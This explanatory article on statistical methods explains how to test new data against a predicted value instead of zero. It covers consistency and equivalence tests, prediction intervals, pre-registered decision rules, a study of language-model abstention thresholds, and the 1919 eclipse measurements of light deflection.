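# Testing new data against a predicted value instead of zero change

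## Two different questions to ask of a new estimate

A hypothesis test checks whether data fit a stated value of an unknown quantity. Researchers may pick any value, but in most published work they pick zero, such as no difference between two groups, no effect of a drug, or no growth. Zero is a good choice for someone who doubts that there is any effect at all, but a poor one when earlier data or a theory has already supplied a number, because the doubt is then about that number. For example, an analyst who has watched the computing power behind AI models double on a steady schedule for years learns very little from hearing that the latest growth is "significantly different from zero".

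The same data therefore allow two tests. A *zero-change test* compares the estimate with zero, and a *consistency test* compares it with the *predicted value*, a number the researcher wrote down before seeing the new data. Both tests use the same arithmetic but can give different results. Everything below treats the predicted value as exactly known, although real predictions are uncertain.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen pointed out in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994) that a null hypothesis can state any value, such as a mean difference of 4 or a correlation of .20. But researchers almost always take "null" to mean zero, so he called the hypothesis of zero effect the "nil hypothesis". He thought it a poor target because two real groups or two real years are never exactly equal, so a large enough sample will always reject zero.

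### One calculation behind intervals and tests

An *estimate* is the number that a sample gives for an unknown quantity, such as average yearly growth. Another sample would have given a somewhat different number, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that sampling error. A *95% confidence interval* is a range that the researcher computes from the data by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. When sampling errors follow the familiar bell curve, the recipe is short:

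interval = estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

To test a particular value, the researcher measures how far the estimate lies from it, in standard errors:

z = (estimate − value) / standard error

The *p-value* for that distance is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the tested value were true and every other assumption of the analysis held. A z of 1.96 in either direction corresponds to p = 0.05, the conventional cut-off for rejecting a value.

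The interval and the test are equivalent. A value lies outside the 95% interval when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z, so z is then beyond ±1.96, which is the condition for p below 0.05. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Connection Between Confidence Intervals and Testing* go through these steps for small samples, where a somewhat larger multiplier replaces 1.96. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) works in the other direction, testing every possible effect size and forming the 95% interval from those with p above 0.05. A published interval therefore gives the results of the zero-change test, the consistency test, and a test against any other value.

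Lancaster University's teaching page *Confidence intervals and hypothesis tests* checks whether November rainfall in Durham averages 70 mm. Sixteen observations gave a mean of 51.3 mm with a standard error of about 6.9 mm. With the small-sample multiplier of 2.13, the confidence interval runs from 36.6 to 66.0 mm. It excludes 70, so the test rejects 70, and the true average is probably lower. The interval also excludes zero by a wide margin, but it was already clear that average rainfall there is above zero.

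A non-zero test value needs a reason behind it. *Using Confidence Intervals*, a chapter of the online textbook *Inferential Thinking*, uses an interval of 26.9 to 27.6 years for the average age of a population of mothers to reject an average of 30. The chapter then says the point of testing 30 is unclear, since no theory or earlier survey had suggested it. Its more natural example tests for zero change. In 22 patients treated for Hodgkin's disease, a score of lung health fell by 28.6 points on average, with a 99% interval of roughly 17 to 41, and the question was whether the lungs had changed at all. Even so, the chapter adds that the size of the drop is more useful to know than the fact that it isn't zero.

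### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a test score has been rising, and earlier data lead a researcher to predict growth of 10 points a year. Depending on the estimate from new data and its standard error, the confidence interval may contain 0, 10, both, or neither.

| Estimate (standard error) | 95% interval | Against 0 | Against 10 | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (2.5) | 1.1 to 10.9 | Excluded: z = 2.4, p = 0.016 | Contained: z = −1.6, p = 0.11 | The score is still growing. The data do not contradict the predicted pace, nor a much slower one. |
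| 6 (1) | 4.0 to 8.0 | Excluded: z = 6, p < 0.001 | Excluded: z = −4, p < 0.001 | The score is still growing, and more slowly than predicted. |
| 6 (4) | −1.8 to 13.8 | Contained: z = 1.5, p = 0.13 | Contained: z = −1, p = 0.32 | The data cannot tell a standstill from the predicted growth. |
| 1 (2) | −2.9 to 4.9 | Contained: z = 0.5, p = 0.62 | Excluded: z = −4.5, p < 0.001 | Growth has fallen well short of the prediction. Whether any remains is open. |

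In three of the four rows, the estimate is 6, which is 4 points below the prediction. The test results differ among these rows only because the standard errors differ. A researcher who reported just "significant growth" would be right whether the standard error was 2.5 or 1, but would leave out that the prediction failed in the more precise study.

The case with an estimate of 1 shows how a zero-change test can mislead in the other direction. The interval ends at 4.9, less than half the predicted pace of 10. That is a striking result, but describing it as "no significant growth" makes it sound as if the data showed nothing new.

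An interval can exclude both 0 and the predicted 10 whether the estimate is above or below the prediction. An estimate of 15 with a standard error of 1 would also exclude both, and would mean faster growth than predicted. A report therefore needs to give the estimate as well as the test results.

### Why "not contradicted" falls short of "confirmed"

With an estimate of 6 and a standard error of 2.5, the test does not reject the prediction of 10, but that does not mean the new data support it. A growth rate of 2 points a year is as far below the estimate as 10 is above it, so both values get the same p-value of 0.11. Data that supported 10 would support 2 equally well, and would support 6 better than either. As Greenland and colleagues explain, any p-value below 1 means that some other value fits the data better than the one being tested.

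Part of the trouble is the word "confidence". Rafi and Greenland's *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) proposes the name "compatibility interval" instead, meaning a range of values more compatible with the data than the values outside it, provided that the background assumptions hold. The paper warns in particular against calling a value "supported" because it lies inside the interval. It also translates p-values into coin tosses. A p-value of 0.05 amounts to about 4.3 bits of information against the tested value, slightly more than four heads in a row from a fair coin. On that scale, the invented data carry about 6 bits against zero growth and about 3 against the predicted 10. Three bits give little reason to abandon the prediction, but it would be odd to cite them as evidence for it.

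The misreading is common even in teaching. *Confidence Intervals to test hypotheses*, a chapter from an online statistics course, opens by telling students that if the hypothesised value falls inside the interval, "we can conclude that we are probably right." It later gives the sounder advice that a wide interval leaves room for values far from the hypothesised one, and quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, for whom a researcher in this position may simply see no need yet to modify the working hypothesis. Others besides students make the mistake. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, readers make fewer errors with intervals than with bare significance tests, but a high proportion still overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

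Noise makes all this worse, because a noisy study passes a consistency test more easily. A researcher who wants the prediction to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data. The test fails to reject a prediction of 10 whenever the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, which is about 8 to 12 with a standard error of 1 and about 2 to 18 with a standard error of 4. If true growth is 6, the prediction is wrong, but the test would still fail to reject it in about 2% of studies with a standard error of 1, 64% with a standard error of 2.5, and 83% with a standard error of 4. The remainder in each case is the test's power.

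The zero-change test creates the opposite incentive, and the psychologist Paul Meehl built a well-known argument on the contrast. Meehl (1967) wrote in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that a physical theory typically predicts a number, so better instruments narrow the band around that number and make the test harder to pass. Most psychological theories predict only that two groups will differ in some direction. Since groups nearly always differ at least slightly, better instruments and larger samples make the test easier to pass. Even with perfect precision, a worthless theory would get the direction right half the time. Meehl also cited data from more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, in which 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables showed a statistically significant association.

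In 1978 Meehl restated the point using weather forecasts. A climate theory that predicts only that it will rain sometime in April is unimpressive when it rains, but one that correctly predicts which days and how many inches, within reasonable tolerance, deserves attention. Testing for zero change in a quantity that has risen for years is close to forecasting rain in April. A consistency test can be closer to predicting the inches, but only if the study is precise enough to detect a wrong prediction.

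The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the contrast but doubts the obvious remedy. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026) he argues that numerical models of human behaviour are gross simplifications that nobody expects to fit exactly, so social scientists should build the best model they can, expect it to fail and improve it when it does. His objection applies to predicted growth rates too, because true growth of exactly 10 points a year is hardly more believable than growth of exactly zero. If the estimate were 9.9 with a standard error of 0.01, a test would reject 10 with a z of −10, even though the estimate is only one per cent below the prediction. When estimates are this precise, the size of the gap matters far more than whether the test rejects the prediction, and the researcher needs to have said beforehand how large a gap would count as disagreement (the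 equivalence margin).

A rejection does not show which assumption was wrong. Greenland and colleagues stress that the p-value tests every assumption of the analysis at once, including the assumption that nobody chose the analysis for its result. An interval may exclude 10 because growth slowed, because the test became harder that year, or because the analyst chose the starting date after looking at the graph.

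### Two meanings of "zero change" for a trend

"No change" is clear enough for a single quantity, such as average rainfall, but it has two meanings for a trend. It can mean that the *slope*, the amount by which the quantity rises per year, is zero, so growth has stopped. It can also mean that the slope is the same as before, so growth continues at the old pace. A summary such as "we found no significant change" could describe either case.

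In the invented example, the new slope is 6 with a standard error of 2.5, which differs significantly from zero, so growth continues. Compared with the old slope of 10, the change is 6 − 10 = −4, with an interval of −8.9 to 0.9, which contains zero, so the change is not significant. Both results are correct, and the best single estimate is still that growth has slowed by 40%.

The z for the change in slope is −4 / 2.5 = −1.6, the same as in the test against 10, because testing whether the slope has changed from a known old value is the same as testing whether the new slope equals that value. A test of "no change in slope" is therefore a consistency test with the old slope as the predicted value. This still holds if the old slope is itself an estimate, but its sampling error then widens the interval for the change.

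A theory might instead predict that growth should by now have slowed to 7 points a year. The new estimate is only 0.4 standard errors from 7, so the data are consistent with this slowdown as well as with the old pace. The result therefore does not prove that nothing has changed, and the slowdown fits the data better.

### Doubling times as slopes

Whether a slope has changed also depends on the scale. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in successive years gains 1, 2, 4 and then 8, so its slope keeps rising on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale to base 2, the same numbers become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, a straight line with a slope of one doubling a year. When analysts of fast-growing quantities call growth steady, they usually mean that the slope is constant on a logarithmic scale, and they tend to report it as a *doubling time*.

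The conversion takes one line. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it equals Q₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ Q(t) = log₂ Q₀ + t/T

which is a straight line in t with slope 1/T. A doubling time of six months is a slope of 2 doublings a year, or fourfold yearly growth. Two years is a slope of 0.5, or growth of about 41% a year, and ten years is a slope of 0.1, or about 7%. (With natural logarithms the slope is 0.693/T, and with base 10 it is 0.301/T.) As growth fades the slope approaches zero and the doubling time grows without limit. "No growth" is thus an infinite doubling time. A negative slope is a halving time.

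You can't test for zero change by checking whether an interval of doubling times contains zero, because a doubling time of zero would mean infinitely fast growth. It is safer to test the slope and convert to doubling times at the end. For example, a predicted doubling time of 8 months is a slope of 1.5 doublings a year. If new data give a slope of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, z is 3.3 against zero, so growth has continued. Against 1.5, z is about −1.7, so the data do not contradict the prediction. The interval for the slope runs from 0.41 to 1.59, which converts to doubling times of about 7.6 to 29 months around an estimate of 12. The converted interval is lopsided because equal steps in slope become unequal steps in months.

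With a standard error of 0.6, the interval for the slope would run from −0.18 to 2.18 and include zero. Converted to months, the interval covers every doubling time longer than about 5.5 months, no growth at all, and slow decline with halving times above about 68 months. An ordinary pair of limits in months can't express that range. When a published doubling time has a very long upper limit, or none, the most likely reason is that the slope behind it was hard to distinguish from zero.

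## How to fix the prediction, its uncertainty and the decision rule in advance

A predicted growth rate, such as 10 points a year, usually comes from earlier data, so it has its own standard error. With other pupils or a different starting year, the same calculation might have given 8 or 11. A test that treats the prediction as exact will therefore find disagreement too often.

If the old and the new estimate come from separate data, their errors are independent and their variances (the squared standard errors) add up. The comparison becomes

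z = (new estimate − predicted value) / √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

Suppose the prediction is 10 and the new estimate is 6, each with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% interval around the new estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.9 and excludes 10. But the prediction is uncertain too, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12, which gives z = −4 / 2.12 = −1.89 and p = 0.06. The difference is not significant at the 5% level.

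Both calculations are correct, but they test different hypotheses. Checking 10 against the new interval tests whether true growth is exactly 10, which is a fair test of a forecaster who published that number with no allowance for error. Dividing by 2.12 tests whether growth has changed since the earlier period, when the true rate was also uncertain. A researcher has to choose between them before seeing the data, because here one gives a rejection and the other doesn't.

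A researcher who knows roughly how precise the new study will be can also use the formula to forecast the new estimate, which should fall within 10 ± 1.96 × 2.12, or 5.8 to 14.2. This *prediction interval* is wider than the confidence interval around the old estimate (7.1 to 12.9) because it allows for the noise in both studies. An estimate of 6 is just inside it.

### Why correct predictions often fall outside the new interval

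A common shortcut is to check whether the 95% interval from one study contains the estimate from the other. When nothing has changed and the two studies are equally precise, this check gives a false alarm for about one pair in six, though most people would expect one in twenty. If each estimate has standard error SE, their difference has a standard error of √2 × SE. The estimates pass if they lie within 1.96 × SE of each other, which is only 1.96 / √2 = 1.386 standard errors of the difference. On a bell curve, 83.4% of the area lies within that distance of the centre, so 16.6% of pairs fail.

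*Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) presents 83.4% as the average share of later estimates that a 95% interval captures, taken over many first studies. The median is higher, at 89.6%, because most intervals have the true value near their centre. Intervals that land far from the true value lower the average, and the 5% that miss it altogether capture fewer than half of later estimates. Error bars of one standard error capture the next result only about 52% of the time.

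Cumming and two colleagues also asked authors from leading journals in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to mark where ten repeat results might plausibly fall around a given interval. Most seemed to believe that a 95% interval captures about 95% of repeat results. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for ecologists, lists the same belief as a false reading.

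How often a correct prediction passes depends on how precise it is compared with the new study. If the prediction's standard error is half that of the new estimate, a correct prediction falls inside the new study's interval 92% of the time. If its standard error is twice that of the new estimate, this drops to 62%. A precise new study will therefore often seem to refute an imprecise prediction that was correct.

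Checking whether the two intervals overlap has the opposite fault, because it rejects equality too rarely. Two 95% intervals of equal width overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the proper test rejects equality at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. For example, estimates of 10 and 5, each with a standard error of 1.5, have overlapping intervals (7.1 to 12.9 and 2.1 to 7.9), but the test gives z = −2.36 and p = 0.02. For intervals of equal width, the overlap check matches the test if each extends 1.386 standard errors either side of its estimate, which is an 83.4% interval. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of measures of ecological diversity, found that comparing 84% intervals closely matches a 5% test, even when the intervals are asymmetric.

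### When the new estimate reuses the old data

Trend analysts often add the latest results to the series and refit all of it. The new estimate then shares data with the old one, so the formula for separate data no longer applies.

Suppose a first batch of data gives 10 with a standard error of 1.5, and a second batch of the same size gives 6. Pooling them gives 8 with a standard error of 1.06. An analyst who compares 8 with 10 as if they were independent gets z = −2 / √(1.5² + 1.06²) = −1.09, which looks like comfortable agreement. But the errors in 8 and 10 are correlated, since half of the pooled estimate is the old estimate. The standard error of the difference needs another term:

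√(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2r × SE_old × SE_new)

where r is the correlation between the two errors. Here r is 0.71, the standard error comes to 1.06, and z is −1.89, the same as for 6 against 10. Pooling has halved the gap without adding any information about change. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, includes the same correction for studies that measure the same people twice. For a prediction, it is simpler to compare it with the fresh data alone.

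Using the same data point in two estimates can exaggerate the change between them. If an analyst measures growth up to 2024 and again from 2024 onwards, a 2024 score that is too high by chance raises the earlier slope and lowers the later one. The errors in the two slopes are then negatively correlated, so the formula for independent estimates gives too small a standard error for their difference.

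### Predicting the next point on a trend

Sometimes the new result is a single observation, such as next year's score, and the prediction comes from a straight line through past observations. The 95% prediction interval is then the value on the line, plus or minus a small-sample multiplier (close to 2 for long series) times

s√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the typical distance of past observations from the line, n is their number, x₀ is the date of the new observation and x̄ is the average past date. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the past dates from x̄. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new observation. The 1/n accounts for error in the height of the line, and the last term accounts for error in its slope, which matters more the further ahead the prediction is.

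Without the 1, the formula gives the band for the *mean line*, which shows where the underlying trend probably runs. Many charts show this narrower band. Its width shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, while the prediction interval stays wide enough to allow for the scatter of single observations.

A study of baseball umpires shows why the choice matters. The home-plate umpire judges whether each pitch the batter lets pass went through the strike zone. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge these calls, with a camera system giving the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026 to see whether umpires had changed how they judge. Umpires' calls had already been changing for years, so comparing 2026 with 2025 would not have settled the question. The researchers instead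 fitted a line to the eleven seasons before the new system and projected it one year forward. They used the prediction interval because they were comparing the line with a new season rather than estimating the average trend.

For eleven yearly observations and a forecast one year ahead, the standard error is 1.19s for a new observation and 0.65s for the mean, where s is the residual standard deviation. The multiplier for a series this short is 2.26, so the prediction interval extends about 2.7s either side of the fitted line, and the confidence band for the mean only about 1.5s. Even if the trend had not changed, a new season's value would fall outside the band for the mean about a quarter of the time.

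Lee and colleagues also gave every season equal weight, because calls varied from year to year by much more than the sampling error within a season. With hundreds of thousands of calls a year, that sampling error is tiny, so a test based on it alone could make almost any season look different from earlier ones.

In 2026 the edge of the zone that umpires called lay further in than the trend predicted, both for the zone as a whole and for three of its four sides. Their calls switched from ball to strike at that edge about as sharply as forecast. For the most common fastball, the band of uncertain calls narrowed from an average of 1.00 inches in earlier seasons to 0.82 inches in 2026, but the existing trend already accounted for the drop. Among six pitch types, the band for curveballs narrowed least, from 1.00 to 0.94 inches, and was the only one to depart significantly from its trend. A test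 for change since the earlier seasons would have given very different results.

The league also changed its official strike zone in 2026. The researchers adjusted for this, but they do not claim that the challenge system alone changed how umpires called pitches. The interval also assumes that the trend is a straight line, so it is too narrow for a trend whose pace drifts, as forecasts of AI training compute later showed. An interval that reaches 2.7s either side of the line is still wide enough for a new value to fall inside it easily. The sharpness of the calls was consistent with the trend, but a different test is needed to show that it followed the trend closely.

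### Testing for agreement

An *equivalence test* starts by assuming disagreement and asks whether the data rule it out. The researcher first sets the equivalence margin, the largest departure from the prediction that would still count as agreement. The usual method, *two one-sided tests*, then takes three steps:

1. Assume that the true value lies below the prediction by at least the margin, and test this at the 5% level.
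2. Assume that it lies above the prediction by at least the margin, and test this at the 5% level too.
3. Conclude that the values agree, within the margin, only if the data reject both assumptions.

This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5% in one tail. The true value can't be too low and too high at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring agreement remains 5%.

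The earlier example had a prediction of 10 and an estimate of 6, each with a standard error of 1.5. Suppose the margin is 2 points. The difference is −4 with a standard error of 2.12, so its 90% interval runs from −7.5 to −0.5. The data rule out growth that beats the prediction by 2 points or more, but not growth that falls short by 2 points or more, so they do not show agreement. The ordinary test did not show a difference either. Lakens calls this result undetermined. The other three possible outcomes of running both tests are different but not equivalent, equivalent but not different, and both different and equivalent, which happens when a very precise study detects a gap too small to matter.

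In this example, no result from the new study could have shown agreement. Even if its estimate had been exactly 10, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from −3.5 to 3.5. An infinitely large study would still leave the prediction's error of 1.5, which gives an interval of about ±2.5. To make agreement possible, the researcher would have to make the prediction more precise, accept a wider margin, or treat 10 as an exact value. Noisy data make it harder to confirm a prediction under this rule, whereas they make it easier in an ordinary consistency test.

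The margin needs a reason. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision or still support the theory. In one of their examples, a drug halves a muscle's force, and earlier work suggests that the muscle's pH would have to fall by about 0.3 to explain this. If the measured change is within 0.1 of zero, acidity is not a sufficient explanation. Some fields have a standard margin. For example, two versions of a medicine count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measured levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, since 1.25 is 1 / 0.80, so they also suit doubling times. For a predicted doubling time of 8 months, they would be 6.4 and 10 months.

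Where theory offers no guidance, Lakens proposes setting the margin at the smallest effect that a researcher has the resources to detect. He applies a related rule to a psychology experiment with 21 people per group, which had suggested that exposure to organic food makes moral judgements harsher. He sets the margin at 0.384 points on a seven-point scale, the effect that the original experiment had only a 33% chance of detecting. A replication with about 90 people per group found average judgements of 5.25 and 5.22, and both one-sided tests rejected effects as large as the margin. However, if the margin depends on resources, a smaller study gets a wider one. For a growth prediction, that would again reward collecting less data.

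### How much precision a test needs

To choose the size of a study, a researcher also needs a rival value, the one that would be true if the prediction were wrong in a way that matters. Suppose the prediction is 10 and the rival is 5. A 5% test rejects 10 when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors away. If the truth is 5, the estimates scatter around 5, and 80% of them will be low enough only if 5 lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit. The gap must therefore be 2.8 standard errors wide:

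standard error ≤ 5 / (1.96 + 0.84) ≈ 1.8

With a standard error of 2.5, the test would miss the slower growth about half the time. The limit of 1.8 applies to the standard error of the difference between the new estimate and the prediction. If the prediction has a standard error of 1.5, the new estimate's standard error must be below about 0.97.

Showing agreement takes more precision. With a margin of 2 and a true value equal to the prediction, 80% power requires a standard error of at most 2 / 2.93, or about 0.68, by the formula Lakens gives. For a slope, extending the series improves precision more than measuring more often. If the observations scatter independently around the line, measuring twice as often over the same period divides the standard error by about 1.4, while measuring at the same rate for twice as long divides it by about 2.8.

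### Comparing two predicted values directly

When two theories predict different numbers, a researcher can skip the separate tests and ask how much better one number fits than the other. The *likelihood ratio* says how many times more probable the observed estimate is under one predicted value than under the other. For bell-shaped errors it depends only on the two z-values:

ratio of A to B = exp[(z_B² − z_A²) / 2]

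An estimate of 6 with a standard error of 2.5 has a z of −1.6 against 10 and 2.4 against 0. The likelihood ratio is exp(1.6), so the data favour 10 over 0 by only about 5 to 1. This support is modest for a result that rejects zero with p = 0.016, because the estimate lies just above 5, the midpoint between the two predictions. The data favour a prediction of 5 over 10 by about 3 to 1.

A prediction can be favoured by a large ratio and still be wrong. If the standard error were 1, the same estimate would favour 10 over 0 by about 22,000 to 1, but both predictions would be wrong because the estimate would lie four standard errors below 10 and six above 0.

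Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed a simpler check in 1994, the *counternull*. This is the value on the other side of the estimate that fits the data exactly as well as the tested one:

counternull = 2 × estimate − tested value

If an estimate of 6 is tested against the predicted 10, the counternull is 2, the slower growth rate that fitted equally well in the earlier example. If an estimate of 6 with a standard error of 4 is tested against zero, the result is not significant, but the counternull is 12, so the data fit growth of 12, above the predicted 10, as well as they fit no growth.

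### What to write down before the data arrive

All these calculations involve choices that an analyst could change after seeing the result. A plan written beforehand fixes those choices. For the test scores, it might contain the following entries.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The predicted value and its source | 10 points a year, from a straight line through all scores from 2016 to 2025 |
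| The question | Is the true rate 10? The plan treats 10 as exact. A test of whether growth has changed would include the prediction's standard error. |
| The new data | Scores from tests held after the date of the plan, up to a stated end date, with a list of reasons for leaving any out |
| The method | The slope of a straight line in points per year, with its standard error from the scatter around the line |
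| The margin and the reason for it | 2 points, because a smaller gap would not change the school's plans |
| The precision needed | A standard error of 0.68 or less |
| The decision rule | Agreement if the 90% interval lies inside 8 to 12, disagreement if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise unresolved |
| Changes in measurement | If the test changes, the researcher stops the main comparison and reports later scores separately |
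| Other analyses | One main test, with everything else labelled exploratory |

The dates of the old data can change a prediction a great deal. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) extrapolated the pre-2022 growth in mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv to August 2026. Using data from 2018 onwards, they found 36.8% more papers in 2026 than the trend predicted. Starting in 2020 raised the excess to 62.1%, because a small difference in slope adds up over several years. They treat the extrapolation as a simple baseline and rely mainly on a comparison with other subjects, which puts the excess at 11.9%. An analyst free to choose the starting year afterwards could have reported either 36.8% or 62.1%. The date of a supposed change of pace can also be chosen afterwards. Searching for the best-fitting date, as in later work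 on Epoch AI's capability index, requires a test that allows for the search.

### An effect that was real and still a "clear no"

Decision rules set in advance matter most when a result is statistically clear but small. Adam Kalai and colleagues, for example, propose telling language models in the prompt how an evaluator will score them. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and declining to answer earns a stated amount t, such as 0.75. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t.

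*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether 12 versions of small open models follow this policy on 1,000 short factual questions. Each model first answered every question and stated how likely its answer was to be correct. It was then given the same questions under the scoring rule, with t set at several values. Moon took the share of questions a model answered when its stated confidence was above t and subtracted the share it answered when its confidence was below t. The difference would be 1 for a model that always acted on its stated confidence and about 0 for one that ignored it.

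Across the ten versions with enough questions on both sides of the threshold, the models answered about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above it (average difference 0.062, 95% interval 0.029 to 0.095, p = 0.001). The difference was significantly above zero, even with the stricter cut-off that Moon applied because the study tested several hypotheses. But the plan also set bands for practical size. An estimate of at least 0.50 would count as a "clear yes", and an upper limit below 0.20 as a "clear no". The upper limit was 0.095, so the result is a clear no, and the difference is far too small to count as following the rule.

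In a second experiment, the models were given the probability that an answer was correct and had to decide whether to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly, they averaged 0.037, with an interval of 0.034 to 0.039. This average is more than 20 standard errors above zero, but it is below 0.10, the limit for counting the result as a clear no.

Bands are less reliable when only the point estimate has to reach them. Another of Moon's measures was how many more correct answers the models withheld than they would have if they had declined the answers they rated least likely to be true. The estimate of 0.068 passed the cut-off of 0.05 for a clear yes, but its interval ran from 0.012 to 0.122. Before any grading, Moon had added a stricter rule that required the lower limit to pass the cut-off too, so the result was "in between".

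Moon had set no margin for one later comparison, between two ways of getting models to decline. The difference was 0.004, with an interval of −0.004 to 0.010. Moon calls this inconclusive and "not evidence of equivalence", because the upper limit was nearly as large as the whole benefit of the better method.

The result for stated confidence has weaknesses that a decision rule can't fix. Most of the models gave a confidence of at least 90% on nearly every question, so relatively few questions fell below the thresholds. The result also depended on the grader. Moon's main grader was another language model, which matched hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies. With a simple text-matching program, which matched 84%, the average difference became −0.032 and the test no longer detected an effect above zero. The main grader is more credible, but the choice of grader belongs in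 the plan because it could have decided whether the study reported an effect at all.

Moon recorded the plan by storing its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The code changes if anyone edits the file. However, the evidence for the early steps is Moon's own record, and the original file no longer exists in the exact form that produced the hash. The only outside timestamp dates from after the models had replied but before any grading, so it shows that the plan for the stated-confidence test existed before the graded results. The second experiment needed no grading, so its results already existed when Moon obtained the timestamp.

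## The 1919 eclipse and its three predicted deflections

During the total solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun to find out whether gravity bends light. If it does, those stars should appear slightly further from the Sun than they do in night-time photographs. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, set out three possibilities for starlight that just grazes the Sun's edge:

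- The star does not shift, because gravity has no effect on light.
- It shifts outwards by 0.87 arcseconds, because light falls under Newton's law as ordinary matter does. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)
- It shifts outwards by 1.75 arcseconds, as Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts.

All three values predated the photographs. Einstein calculated the smaller shift in 1911, and according to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had derived a similar figure from Newtonian physics in 1804. Einstein's finished theory of 1915 doubled the shift, because in that theory the Sun also curves the space around it. The theory had no constant he could have adjusted afterwards. Each prediction was therefore an exact number, and only the measurements had standard errors.

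### Measuring the shift

Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil. One was an astrograph, a wide-field telescope for photographing stars, and the other had a four-inch lens. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took a second astrograph to Principe, an island off West Africa. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, directed the project.

The astronomers compared each eclipse photograph with a night-time photograph of the same stars and measured how far the images had moved, typically about a hundredth of a millimetre. A slight change in the telescope's magnification would also move the images. Kennefick (2007) explains in *Not Only Because of Theory* that gravity moves the stars nearest the Sun most, whereas a change in magnification moves those furthest from it most. With enough sharp images, an analyst can separate the two effects.

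At Sobral, the 4-inch telescope gave seven good plates showing seven stars each. The astrograph there gave 16 measurable plates, but they were out of focus. Cloud spoiled most of the Principe photographs, leaving two usable plates with five stars each.

The 1920 report gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds for the 4-inch telescope, with a "probable error" of 0.12, and 1.61 for Principe, with a probable error of 0.30. Half of all errors fall within the probable error. On a bell curve, it equals 0.6745 standard errors, so the standard errors are 0.178 and 0.445. The report's main figure for the Sobral astrograph was 0.93, and it gave no error for it. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, recalculated the deflections from the published star positions and got 1.99, 1.61 and 0.95, so the original arithmetic was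 sound.

| Telescope | Deflection (standard error) | 95% interval | Against 0 | Against 0.87 | Against 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 (0.178) | 1.63 to 2.33 | z = 11.1, p < 0.001 | z = 6.2, p < 0.001 | z = 1.3, p = 0.20 |
| Principe astrograph | 1.61 (0.445) | 0.74 to 2.48 | z = 3.6, p < 0.001 | z = 1.7, p = 0.10 | z = −0.3, p = 0.75 |
| Sobral astrograph | 0.93 (none reported) | none | no test | no test | no test |

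The Principe plates alone exclude zero deflection but not the Newtonian value. Eddington wrote that they made the Newtonian half-deflection "at least very improbable", but a p-value of 0.10 is too weak to support that claim. Mistaking his probable error for a standard error gives z = 2.5, which would appear to support it. The two theories' predictions differ by 0.88 arcseconds, or about two of Principe's standard errors. Even if Einstein was right, the plates therefore had only an even chance of rejecting Newton's value at the 5% level. Their result favours Einstein's value by a likelihood ratio of only about 4 to 1.

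The 4-inch telescope's measurement excludes both zero and the Newtonian value. It is consistent with Einstein's value, but a deflection of 2.21 would fit equally well. If the astronomers had set an equivalence margin of 0.44, half the distance between the two theories' predictions, an equivalence test would not have shown agreement, because the 90% interval runs from 1.69 to 2.27, past the upper limit of 2.19. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody argue that the expeditions set out to choose between three widely spaced values. The 4-inch plates were precise enough for that, and later experiments could test how accurate general relativity is.

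### The plates that Dyson discounted

The official result left out the deflection of 0.93, which is close to Newton's value. In 1980 the philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour attributed the verdict in Einstein's favour to Eddington's bias. They argued that the Sobral astrograph's plates were about as good as those from Principe, so the astronomers had no grounds for dropping one set and keeping the other. They also objected that Eddington had set up a "false trichotomy" by allowing only three possible answers. Later books made the charge more strongly, and some readers concluded that Eddington had faked his results.

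Letters and worksheets from the time do not support this story. Kennefick concludes from them that Dyson made the decision, and that Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, took no part in analysing the Sobral plates. Dyson was a sceptic who wrote in 1920 that the result was "contrary to my expectations". His first draft had averaged the two Sobral results, which gave 1.83, close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to get still better agreement with the theory by combining a result that agreed with it and one that did not.

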